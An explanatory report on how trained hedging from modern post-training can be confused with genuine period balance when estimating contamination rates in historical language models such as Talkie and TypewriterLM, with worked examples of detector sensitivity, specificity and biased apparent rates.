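# How misread balance and hedging bias contamination estimates for historical language models

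## Historical language models and what a contamination rate measures

A historical language model is a language model pretrained only on text from before a stated cutoff date. Language models are programs that learn to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text, and pretraining is the long first stage of this training. An ordinary chatbot learns from the web, which includes later writing about the past. A model with a cutoff of 1913 should contain nothing about the First World War, and its vocabulary and opinions should come from text printed before the cutoff. Researchers also call these models vintage or history language models.

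Historians want language models trained only on text from the period they study because such models lack hindsight. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot forget the war that followed, and they argue that no prompt fully removes that knowledge. A model trained only on the period has "no posterior knowledge to suppress", as Kocur (2026) writes in *Wieszcz-XIX*, an account of Polish models built this way. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth also hope to use such models to extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back to years before opinion surveys. Computer scientists have other uses for these models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) want to know how well a model can anticipate events after its cutoff, and whether one that has never seen a computer program can learn to write one from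 a few examples.

Some objections apply to any historical language model. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, point out that the printed and digitised record of 1930 comes largely from white, male and elite writers, so a model trained on it gives their views as the views of the time. This problem with the sources would remain even if everything after pretraining went perfectly. This report is about bias that may come from the later training. Suppose a historian asks a model with a 1913 cutoff whether women should have the vote, and gets a careful answer with something for each side. The caution may come from the books of the period or from the modern training that taught the model to chat. If it comes from the modern training, the answer is poor evidence about 1913.

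### The models, before and after post-training

Five models come up most often. Their size is given in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens, English |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens, English, from 1700 on |
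| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | several, from 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | English |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | about 2.9 billion tokens, from 28,035 British books |

Levine and his co-authors built Talkie. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM, and their paper, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), also gives the figures for GPT-1900. The Ranke-4B row follows Kocur's summary, and the details of Mr. Chatterbox come from the model card that Willison (2026) reprints.

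Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given the opening of a letter, it will write more of the letter, but given a question, it may well write three more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat partner, using example answers and feedback on which answers are better. Most of these projects have used a modern AI system somewhere in that stage. Talkie's makers had one grade Talkie's answers, and GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern models wrote. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, notes that Mr. Chatterbox also relied on synthetic conversations from modern models. TypewriterLM's makers took the answers themselves from pre-1913 documents to avoid this.

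A researcher could avoid the influence of modern systems by staying with the base model, but it is worse at writing period prose freely. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model represents English-language writing of 1831 to 1930, and it scores both versions of Talkie. When scored only on the probabilities it gave to real period answers, the base version did slightly better than the post-trained version on period composition (24.9% against 23.8%) and much better on knowledge and inference (44.0% against 25.1%). When the models wrote freely, the post-trained version scored 32.9 on composition and the base version 12.6, on a scale where genuine period passages average 90. So anyone who wants to ask questions and read the answers ends up with the post-trained version, which modern systems have influenced.

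### Leaked facts can be checked

Two different things can go wrong with a cutoff, and they need separate names. Temporal leakage is text or facts from after the cutoff that slipped into the training data. Contamination, as the word is used here, means modern habits or values that post-training has put into a historical model's answers. (Usage varies. Göttlich and his co-authors call a modern model "contaminated" when it has hindsight, and machine-learning researchers use the word for test questions that turn up in training data.)

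Leakage mostly comes from misdated documents. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could list the New Deal laws that Roosevelt signed, and Levine and colleagues report that the released version has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. According to the maker's page, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base version of GPT-1900 includes some post-1900 data. TypewriterLM gave a 1918 date for the founding of Czechoslovakia, and its makers found a likely source in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The serial began in 1882, so the volume passed a filter that read the starting year.

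Because leaked facts have dates, researchers can test for them systematically. Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called History-Event from 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, collected from Wikipedia's century timelines, and used it for two tests. The first measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model. For the historical models, this improbability rises around the cutoff, as expected, but Luo and colleagues say that the test cannot rule out leakage.

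So they also asked each model whether it knew of the event, what it was and what year it happened. They dropped events whose description contained a year, which left 2,148, and then kept the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, could answer correctly. Every historical model got the same 1,744 questions, and the same Gemini model graded the answers by two standards. The strict standard requires the right year and some correct information beyond what the question gave. The relaxed standard doesn't require the year. Correct answers count as knowledge if the event came before the cutoff and as leakage if it came after.

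Across the eight model versions tested, which did not include Ranke-4B, the highest leakage rate was 0.1% by the strict standard and 0.9% by the relaxed one. The strict maximum came from one version of TypewriterLM (about one event in 1,168), and the relaxed maximum came from post-trained Talkie (about nine in 1,025).

These numbers are low, but some of them mean little. Mr. Chatterbox correctly recalled only 0.2% of events from *before* its cutoff, so its near-absence of leakage is expected. Talkie's figure is more informative because its post-trained version recalled 34.5% of earlier events by the strict standard and 53.3% by the relaxed one. Tests can also miss contamination. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, searched the training corpus of a classical Chinese model with an intended cutoff of 1840 and found at least four books that seem to have been written later, along with 2,741 notes by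 a 1924 editor in one medical classic. None of Liu's tests on the finished model exposed any of this material.

Still, with facts there is an agreed way to settle each case, which is to check whether the event happened after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues concede that their test may miss leakage of post-1913 social values, which they say is hard to detect because someone has to elicit particular responses and then judge them. Both steps involve choices that a list of dated events does not. Filters for dated facts do not help much either. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a careful one, in which a small modern model reads each post-training example and keeps only those that mention no real events, real people or specific dates. A sentence such as "there are good arguments on both sides, and much depends on your circumstances" would pass, since it contains nothing that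 could go out of date.

### What the rate counts

Trained hedging is two-sidedness, disclaimers or evasion that come from modern post-training. Period balance is two-sided or cautious argument that follows the conventions of the model's own period. The contamination rate is the share of a model's answers, on a fixed set of prompts, that show trained hedging. The rate captures only part of contamination, since a historical model that firmly asserted an opinion from the 1990s would be contaminated, but that answer would not raise the rate.

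A contamination rate based on hedging depends on the prompts, because some questions give a model nothing to hedge about. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about disputed matters such as tariffs and divorce, and 30 of its answers contain trained hedging. The rate is 30%. Adding 100 requests for recipes and definitions, none of which draws a hedge, lowers the same model's rate to 15%. Both figures are correct, but neither is meaningful without its list of prompts. For the question historians care about, the list should consist of questions that people disputed at the time and that a writer of the time could have answered.

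Some prompts distort the contamination rate because they call for balance or hedging. Any competent model will give the arguments on each side when asked for them. A model asked about something unknown at the time should admit ignorance, and *Chronologic* has 62 such questions, for which declining is the correct response. The way a prompt describes the speaker also matters. When Underwood and colleagues gave the modern model GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong social setting, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points. Asking for the view of "a prudent clergyman" may produce caution that a bare question would not, so the framing has to stay fixed when comparing models.

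A contamination rate should also count only the output of the model being measured. Polay and colleagues reproduce Talkie's reply to a question about whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Talkie bluntly refuses, gives a racist reason and presents no second side. One answer like this shows that post-training has not made Talkie hedge everywhere, but it can't show how often Talkie hedges. On the public site, a separate model now covers the reply with a notice that it may be inappropriate. The notice reflects modern caution, but a rate for Talkie should leave it out because Talkie did not write it.

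Then there is the unit. Here is an invented answer to the question whether a married woman should control her own property:

> She ought to control it. The law in this country already permits it, and no household has fallen in consequence. An honest husband loses nothing by it. A spendthrift is prevented from ruining his children. There are, however, many valid perspectives on this issue, and each person must decide what is right for them.

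The contamination rate of a text depends on the unit counted. Suppose the last sentence of a five-sentence answer is trained hedging and the first four are clean. The rate is 20% if the unit is the sentence and 100% if it is the answer. Now put that answer in a conversation with three others, each five clean sentences long. The rate becomes 5% by sentence, 25% by answer and 100% by conversation.

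The answer is a more useful unit than the sentence or the conversation. A sentence often cannot be judged alone, because "much may be said on the other side" could introduce a rebuttal or replace one. Long conversations nearly always contain some trained hedging, so a rate based on conversations would depend heavily on their length. If every answer had an independent 10% chance of trained hedging (again an invented figure), a conversation of ten answers would have a 65% chance of containing at least one hedged answer, since 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65. From here on, the unit is the answer, and an answer counts as contaminated if it contains at least one hedged sentence that comes from post-training.

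That last condition is hard to check because trained hedging is defined by its origin, which can't be determined from an answer alone. Strictly, the comparison is with what the same model would have answered if its post-training had carried no modern influence, which nobody can observe directly. The base model is one stand-in, but its free answers are weak, as the *Chronologic* scores show. Talkie's makers also trained a "modern twin", a model of the same design that learned from the web, but its pretraining differs too, so it cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

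Period writing on the same question is another stand-in, but it varies. Underwood and colleagues note that people disagreed with each other as much in 1876 as they do in 2026. TypewriterLM's sources span two centuries and range from sermons to parliamentary debates. A degree of caution that was normal in a learned review might be odd in a campaign pamphlet, so anyone who appeals to "what the period would have said" has to state which kind of text and which years they mean.

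No published contamination rate for hedging in a historical language model has turned up as of October 2026. Luo and colleagues report none for TypewriterLM or the models they compare it with. The nearest published measure is probably *Chronologic*'s score for authentic style, which comes from a classifier trained to separate real historical text from machine-written imitations. Talkie scores 32.6 out of 100 before post-training and 32.1 after. The score measures prose style, so an evasive answer in good Edwardian prose could do well on it. The small drop therefore does not establish that post-training did little harm.

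### How a count goes wrong

Reading ten thousand answers by hand would take too long, so in practice a detector labels them. The detector may be a list of telltale phrases, a classifier trained for the task, or a language model used as a judge. The share of answers it flags is the apparent rate. Checking a detector requires gold labels, which are treated as correct for the check.

A detector can make two errors. A false alarm is an uncontaminated answer that it flags, typically one with period balance. Suppose a model writes, on the tariff:

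> Much may be urged for the duty, and not a little against it, for what the manufacturer gains the farmer must pay. Upon the whole I incline to retain it.

If that is the manner the model learned from its period sources, the answer is clean, but a detector that looks for two sides will flag it. A miss is an answer with trained hedging that the detector fails to flag. The hard cases are disguised hedging, which is trained hedging in period vocabulary, with no modern wording to give it away:

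> It would ill become me to pronounce upon so grave a question. The judicious reader will weigh the counsels of both parties, and be governed by his own conscience.

A phrase list that contains "valid perspectives" matches nothing in either answer. Both answers and their origins are invented. If a Victorian editor had sincerely written the second one, as could have happened, flagging it would be a false alarm.

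Sensitivity is the share of contaminated answers that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of uncontaminated answers that it does not flag. If 20 answers in a hypothetical set of 100 contain trained hedging and the detector flags 15 of them, its sensitivity is 75%. If it leaves 72 of the other 80 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. It has flagged 23 answers in total, 8 of them wrongly, so the apparent contamination rate is 23%, while the true rate is 20%.

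## How period balance and trained hedging come to look alike

People commonly published and read two-sided arguments in the period that historical models learn from. AI companies now train their own models to weigh both sides, partly for reasons a Victorian would have recognised.

### Two-sided argument before 1930

In 1896 J. B. Askew's *Pros and Cons* set out the arguments on both sides of "the leading controversies of the day" for British newspaper readers and debaters. The same year, W. DuBois Brookings and Ralph Curtis Ringwalt published *Briefs for Debate* in the United States, which outlined the affirmative and negative cases on each question. A debater looked up the question and used whichever side he had to argue. A model trained on books like these could answer a question about Irish Home Rule or the silver currency with arguments for both sides and no conclusion, and that answer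 would fit the period.

John Stuart Mill had defended the habit of mind in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859): "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He adds that someone who cannot answer the other side's reasons has no ground for preferring either opinion, and that the rational position for him is "suspension of judgment". Out of context, that phrase could come from a chatbot, but Mill is describing someone who has not yet learned the opposing case. He wants people to hear that case from those who believe it and then hold an opinion they can defend, and *On Liberty* itself takes a side throughout.

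Some writers withheld judgement because their job required it. An encyclopaedia contributor writing on a disputed point of theology or economics would often give each named authority's view in turn without settling the dispute. An English judge summing up to a jury went through the evidence for both parties and left the jurors to decide the facts. Historical models are trained on some courtroom prose. Talkie's training text includes case law, and TypewriterLM's includes 39 million tokens from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court.

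These examples show that the convention existed, but not how common it was. A lot of the period's balance also came from publications rather than individual writers. *The Nineteenth Century*, a monthly review that James Knowles founded in 1877, ran "symposia" in which several contributors discussed one question, such as how a decline in religious belief would affect morality. Each contributor mostly argued for his own side, so the balance was in the symposium as a whole.

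A question in the *Chronologic* benchmark asks how central Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, as the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu points out that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. One of the wrong answers that Underwood and colleagues supply is also a real period text, from a colonial government commission of 1882, and it credits Macaulay with having "turned the scale". Both texts are one-sided. A model that answered for Basu by giving each view its due would attribute to one writer a balance that appears only when many writers' texts are collected.

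Individual writers did make concessions. Another *Chronologic* question comes from J. G. Barnard, a US Army engineer who considered in 1861 whether rifled guns would replace all smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. Barnard grants that it is "doubtless true that they are destined to play an important part hereafter". He then says they would be most useful for setting fire to wooden ships at long range. GPT-4o, a modern model from OpenAI, answered the same question by giving each type of gun its own role and concluding that "both will coexist in our armament". This answer scored 0.16 on Underwood and colleagues' scale, where a genuine passage averages 0.9. The judge gave no reasons, but Underwood and colleagues suspect that a remark about rifled technology maturing showed too much knowledge of the future. If so, the low score had little to do with balance, and a reader looking only for concessions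 would have found them in both texts.

### How modern habits enter Talkie

Levine and colleagues built their own three-stage post-training process for Talkie because ready-made question-and-answer data would have brought in modern knowledge and modern expectations of a chat assistant.

In the first, they made pairs of instructions and responses from period books with a regular structure, then trained the base model on them. These books included etiquette manuals such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859), letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and collections of fables. Any caution Talkie picked up here came from period authors.

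In the second stage, Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge. They generated prompts for various tasks, such as summarising a document or answering a direct request for information, and had Talkie respond. They then trained Talkie on these responses by direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less so. During this training, the judge's average rating of how well Talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts held back for testing.

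The third stage was another round of training on example conversations, this time between Talkie and a larger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The conversations were "rejection-sampled": the developers generated more than they needed and kept the better ones. Levine and colleagues do not say how the developers judged which were better.

Talkie's developers write that AI feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". They report that the earlier, smaller Talkie came out of this stage "speaking in listicles", the numbered lists of web journalism. They hope eventually to use historical base models as the judges instead.

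The listicles show that preference training can give a historical model a modern habit of presentation that its makers did not want. A slight increase in the share of answers that end without a conclusion would be much harder to notice than a listicle, and Levine and colleagues do not report measuring it.

### Why the judge might prefer balance

Sonnet 4.6 rated how well Talkie followed instructions, and nobody has reported that it was told to reward balance. But a model's general standard for a good answer may still affect its ratings, and Anthropic trains its models to treat balance as part of a good answer on political questions.

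Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains why the company trains Claude to give balanced answers on political questions. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair, and argues that a model which pushes one view, openly or subtly, fails to respect users' independence and to help them form their own judgments. Claude should therefore "err on the side of providing balanced information" on political questions and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained for this by rewarding answers that better match a set of written character traits. One trait is to discuss controversial topics "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides".

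Anthropic wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, which is nearly what Mill asked of anyone who wanted to hold an opinion. But Mill expected a person who had heard both sides to reach a view and argue for it, while Claude's default on controversial questions is to leave that to the user.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of how the company wants its models to behave, lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics among the defaults that a business using Claude can turn off. Another default is to add a disclaimer to a persuasive essay telling the reader what it leaves out. The document also warns against excessive caveats, so Anthropic is not asking for hedging in general. Anthropic says that it uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to construct synthetic training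 data.

Anthropic is not alone in this. OpenAI claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had less political bias than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). AI companies also face political pressure, since President Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring US federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had begun training for even-handedness more than a year before the order.

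Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% for even-handedness. The test measures whether a model helps equally with two requests on the same topic from opposite political positions, not how often it hedges. A model that wrote a fierce essay for each side would score well. Anthropic's 2025 evaluation separately measured the share of responses that acknowledge opposing views, which was far lower, at 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest among the six models tested. Those figures are for older models, and many of the prompts asked for one-sided writing such as persuasive essays. They also reflect the standing instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's own website, which a developer using the model as a judge would not normally have.

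Research on other AI judges gives the worry some support. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how often models and people preferred answers that had been altered to have a particular fault. Reward models, which score answers during preference training, favoured vague answers more than people did. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), GPT-4o judged answers to questions on which people disagree, and it gave very low scores to bare stances such as "Agree". Neither result is directly about balance, since an answer can be both vague and one-sided, and a judge can mark down a one-word reply for being uninformative. Neither experiment tested Sonnet 4.6. Together, the results make it plausible that a modern judge would steer a model away from the blunt reply that many writers in 1913 would have given, but the size of that effect on Talkie is unknown.

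### Disclaimers in modern models

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) provide the nearest published count of a modern habit in imitation period prose. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, they asked ordinary modern models to write as if in the early twentieth century. Depending on the model, as many as 20% of outputs contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by the thing not yet known.

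The 20% figure should not be applied to Talkie or TypewriterLM. It comes from the worst model tested, and all the models tested were trained on the modern web. They could disclaim a later discovery only because it was in their training data, so a historical model trained on text that never mentions the discovery has much less opportunity to make this mistake. The disclaimers also concern knowledge, not disputes. They are easy to catch because no one writing in 1914 would describe his own year from the outside, so a detector that did well on them might still miss a hedge that stays in character.

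### Hedging in period words

TypewriterLM's makers were stricter than Talkie's. They built each training answer from a passage printed before 1913 and accepted it only if every word appeared in the passage or on a short list of grammatical words, such as pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. Numbers also had to come from the passage. The program allowed small changes of word form and repaired scanning errors.

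This keeps out "valid perspectives", unless some passage happens to contain both words. It has less control over hedging, because hedges in English depend heavily on the grammatical words that the rule lets in. Take an invented source passage:

> The duty will protect the manufacturer. The poor will pay for it in the price of bread.

And an invented answer built from it:

> The duty may protect the manufacturer, but the poor may pay for it in the price of bread.

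The second version adds only "may" and "but", an auxiliary verb and a conjunction, so it would pass if both are on the list. Yet these words turn two firm predictions into a cautious weighing of possibilities. Luo and colleagues do not report that this happened in their data. Human reviewers checked the smaller of their two training sets (about 1,000 examples) for historical coherence and leaked knowledge, but a reviewer looking for leaked knowledge would have had no reason to object to this sentence.

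Modern preferences could also enter through the choice of answers, even if every answer were taken word for word from the period. For the smaller set, Luo and colleagues used a language model to rank the candidates by quality and by how well they worked on their own, then kept the top ones. For the larger set, they used a language model to filter question-and-answer pairs for coherence, which left 287,860 pairs. Selection by a language model would probably favour balanced passages, but this is an inference that they did not test.

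Suppose a pool of 1,000 authentic passages contains 200 that give both sides. The judge keeps 40% of the two-sided passages and 20% of the rest, which gives 80 two-sided passages out of 240. The share of balanced writing has gone from 20% to 33%, and a historian could check every one of the 240 against its source without finding a modern word. (All of these figures are invented.)

A judge that selects passages which stand on their own may pick surveys of opinion over polemics, even if it has no preference for balance. A speech that begins by attacking the last speaker's remarks makes little sense without them, whereas an encyclopaedia's survey of opinion needs no such context. Luo and colleagues did include some material that works against this tendency, in 15 example dialogues that use parliamentary speeches from 1853 to 1864 word for word, but these make up only about 1.5% of the 1,030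 examples in their set.

Measures of period style offer little protection against this. Underwood and colleagues estimated the date that each model's prose seemed to come from. Talkie's free answers sounded about 30 years too late on average before post-training and about 13 years too late after it, even though the post-training used a modern judge. The period manuals may explain the improvement, but either way, a detector that dates prose would be less likely to flag the post-trained answers.

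The same researchers also show that a modern habit of thought may barely change the vocabulary. An 1888 medical textbook has the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model asked about the cause of blood flow wrote of "the primary driver". Every word in the model's answer existed in 1888, but the textbook commits to a single cause, which the model avoids doing. A detector could still catch the phrase, because "primary driver" is rare before 1960. It might find nothing in the example of Barnard's guns. Claude Opus 5's imitation of Barnard ranked just below one of his two genuine passages, and almost the only fault the human editors found was that it condensed his whole argument too neatly.

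### Authentic balance, but too much of it

One case fits neither period balance nor trained hedging well. Talkie's first stage of post-training used encyclopaedias and etiquette manuals because their layout, which campaign pamphlets lack, makes it easy to extract questions and answers. A model trained on answers from encyclopaedias may learn to respond to any question with an encyclopaedia entry. Etiquette manuals commonly advised readers to avoid politics and religion in company, so a model could also have learned evasion from a genuine Victorian source.

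Answers from such a model can mislead as a group even if each one is authentic in form. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 people writing on divorce in 1913 would have given both sides, and that the tuned model does so in 60 of every 100 answers. About 30 of the balanced answers are surplus, but no reader could tell which ones, because any of the 60 could have come from the period. A historian who took the 60% at face value would conclude that people were far more tentative about divorce than they were.

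Whether the surplus counts as contamination depends on where it came from. If the model learned the habit from a Victorian encyclopaedia, the habit is not modern, even though someone chose the encyclopaedia in 2026. A researcher should then exclude the surplus from the contamination rate and report it separately as a skew in the sources. If the surplus arose because a modern judge kept preferring the balanced answer, it is trained hedging and belongs in the rate. The answers could be identical in the two cases. Comparing two versions of the same model on the same prompts, one trained on the period manuals alone and the other also trained with the modern judge, would help to distinguish the two causes. Levine and colleagues have published no such comparison for Talkie.

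### What a reader could look for

The cues below are meant for labeling a single answer. They come from the examples so far and from general knowledge of the period. No published test of them on a historical model's answers has turned up, so they are hypotheses, and any of them can lead to either error.

| Cue | Suggests trained hedging | How it causes a false alarm | How it causes a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
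| Stock phrases | Modern formulas such as "valid perspectives" | The list includes words that period writers also used | The hedge uses period vocabulary |
| Named parties | "Some" and "others" hold the views | A period essayist wrote "some maintain" | The answer names free traders and protectionists but still avoids the question |
| Closing verdict | The answer stops without one | The model is following a judge's summing-up or a debating manual | A token conclusion follows a page of evasion |
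| Concern for the reader's feelings | The answer reassures the reader that any view is acceptable | The model is following a clergyman's letter or an etiquette manual | The evasion is cold and impersonal |
| Whether the question was open | The answer hedges on something settled then but disputed now | A period dissenter had reopened the matter | People disputed the question in both periods |

Stock phrases are the easiest cue to automate, but an overly broad list can match period prose as well as trained hedging. Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives checks for statements with "however" and "although". That may be reasonable for a modern chatbot, but one of Barnard's genuine passages from 1861 has "however" in its second sentence.

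The last cue is probably the most informative because it doesn't depend on style. An assistant's training gives it a modern sense of which questions are controversial. Anthropic's examples of sensitive topics include abortion, gun control and immigration, and its 2025 evaluation dealt mainly with current American politics. A writer in 1896 would have drawn up a different list, with bimetallism and Irish Home Rule near the top. A model's caution should therefore be concentrated on subjects that are controversial now if it comes from modern training, and on the disputes of the period if it comes from the period. Tariffs and immigration are poor test questions because they were controversial then and still are.

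This cue can mislead, though. A judge that rewards any answer with several sides would train a model to hedge on bimetallism as readily as on abortion, and that hedging would look like period balance. A question is also "settled" only among certain people. Theological questions that an Anglican bishop thought closed were still open in the secularist press.

In practice, a single answer often contains conflicting cues. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes Talkie's reply when asked whether there would be a second world war. The reply predicted that there would not, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It then warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe, listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints, and ended by saying that peace depended on a "multitude of factors, none of which can safely be neglected".

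The answer gives a verdict and names the parties, which suggests period balance. Its vocabulary fits the period, which is equally consistent with period balance and disguised hedging. The question was open in 1930, and a careful newspaper editor might have qualified a forecast this way. But the last sentence adds no information and weakens the verdict, as a chatbot's closing sentence often does. Two readers could reasonably disagree about whether the answer is contaminated, and nothing in the text would show which of them was right.

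## How false alarms and misses distort the rate, and what filtering then removes

A detector can mislabel many individual answers and still give the right contamination rate if its false alarms and misses are equal in number, but they seldom are. Which error is more common depends on how good the detector is and how much contamination there is.

### From the true rate to the apparent rate

Let p be the true contamination rate, q the apparent rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, all written as fractions. Contaminated answers make up p of the total, and the detector flags a fraction Se of them. Uncontaminated answers make up the other 1 − p, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two groups gives the apparent rate:

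q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The formula comes from medical testing. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, explain that the share of people who test positive typically differs from the share who have the disease, because tests produce both false alarms and misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to language models used as judges. Their judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for marking them as contaminated or clean.

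Suppose a historical model answers 1,000 questions on which people of its period disagreed. These numbers, like all those for hedging detectors in what follows, are invented:

| Type of answer | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained hedging | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Period balance | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| Neither | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 170 | 830 |

The detector's sensitivity is 80% (80 of 100) and its specificity is 90% (810 of 900). With a true rate of 10%, the apparent rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17, or 17%.

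The detector misses 20% of contaminated answers and wrongly flags only 10% of clean ones, but it still overestimates the contamination rate because there are nine times as many clean answers. Haile and Kronthaler (2025), in *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates*, write the error in the rate as the false alarms minus the misses, (1 − p)(1 − Sp) − p(1 − Se). Here that is 9 points minus 2 points, an overestimate of 7 points.

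Only 80 of the 170 flagged answers, or 47%, are contaminated. If a researcher picked flagged answers to illustrate modern influence, each one would be slightly more likely to show genuine period balance than contamination.

Suppose another model has far more trained hedging, most of it in good period prose. Of 1,000 answers, 400 are contaminated, and the detector misses half of them. It also flags 60 of the 600 clean answers, so its specificity is still 90%. In total, the detector flags 200 + 60 = 260 answers, or 26%, when the true rate is 40%.

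In this case 77% of the flagged answers are contaminated, so a researcher who checked only those would probably think this detector was better than the one that reported 17%. But its rate is off by 14 points, compared with 7 for the other detector. Reading the flagged answers can expose false alarms but not the 200 misses, which are all among the unflagged answers.

### Where the errors cancel

The apparent rate equals the true rate when there are as many false alarms as misses, which means (1 − p)(1 − Sp) = p(1 − Se). Solving for p gives

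p = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se))

For a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, this is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one third. Below that rate the detector overestimates, and above it the detector underestimates:

| True rate | Apparent rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | +10 |
| 10% | 17% | +7 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 60% | 52% | −8 |
| 100% | 80% | −20 |

The true rate at which false alarms and misses cancel out differs between detectors. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overestimates the rate whenever the true rate is below 75%. So a raw figure of 30% could be too high from one detector and too low from another.

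The same test can also overstate the rate at one time and understate it at another. Haile and Kronthaler describe a Swiss study that tested schoolchildren for coronavirus antibodies in five rounds, using a test with 94% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity. By the formula above, the test's false positives and misses cancel out when the true rate is about 12%. In June 2020, 4.0% of the children tested positive, and Haile and Kronthaler expect that uncorrected figure to be about half a percentage point too high. In June 2022, 94.5% tested positive, and they expect that figure to be 5.6 percentage points too low.

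When misses and false alarms are equal in number, they cancel out in the total, but the individual labels are still wrong. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 labels 900 answers, of which 300 are contaminated. It misses 60 of the 300 and wrongly flags 60 of the other 600. It therefore flags 300 answers, which is the correct total, but mislabels 120.

Those 120 labels matter when the researcher splits the answers by topic. Suppose half of the 900 answers concern questions that are controversial today and half concern disputes that have died out. If the modern judge has taught the model to hedge mainly on today's controversies, there might be 270 contaminated answers in the first half (60%) and 30 in the second (about 7%). The detector would flag 52% and 15%, so the first figure would be about 8 points too low and the second about 8 points too high. The contrast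 between the topics, which is the best evidence that the hedging is modern, would shrink from 53 points to 37.

*Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* reports a similar result from a simulated test that looks for many strains of one infection at once, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.75% for each strain. The true prevalence of individual strains ranged from zero to 3.8%. Despite its high specificity, the test overestimated the prevalence of most strains, because most were rare. The overestimates were largest for the rarest strains, and the underestimates were largest for the most common ones. A table of contamination rates for fifty topics would have the same problem, and a hedging detector is unlikely to reach 99.75% specificity.

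Researchers who know the sensitivity and specificity can invert the formula to estimate the true rate, but many don't. Haile and Kronthaler reviewed 314 studies from 2022 that estimated how many people had coronavirus antibodies, and about three quarters made no correction. Among the uncorrected studies that reported both figures for their test, 60% were probably within one percentage point of the truth. But the expected errors ranged from 12.2 points too low to 7.1 points too high, even though the tests were mostly good, with a median specificity of 99.6% across the studies reviewed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, says that reporting uncorrected judge outputs has also become common practice for language models. A contamination rate published this way for a historical model would be an apparent rate.

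### Comparisons between models

A researcher might hope that the errors matter less in a comparison, since they affect both models. This is partly true if the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Subtracting one apparent rate from the other then gives

q₁ − q₂ = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p₁ − p₂)

When two models are compared, the false alarms they share drop out, and the real difference is multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. For a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, J is 0.7. If a change to post-training cuts the true rate from 30% to 10%, the apparent rate falls from 31% to 17%, so a 20-point improvement looks like 14 points. Apart from chance variation in the sample, the ranking is right whenever J is above zero. When J is zero, the detector flags contaminated and clean answers equally often, and the comparison is uninformative.

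But two historical models are unlikely to have the same error rates. In the 1,000-answer example, all the false alarms came from period balance, and the detector flagged 30% of the answers that had it. The 90% specificity therefore depends on how much period balance the model produces. Suppose two models have no trained hedging, but because their period sources differ, one gives balanced answers to 50% of the questions and the other to 10%. If the detector flags 30% of the balanced answers from each, the estimated contamination rates are 15% and 3%, although both true rates are zero.

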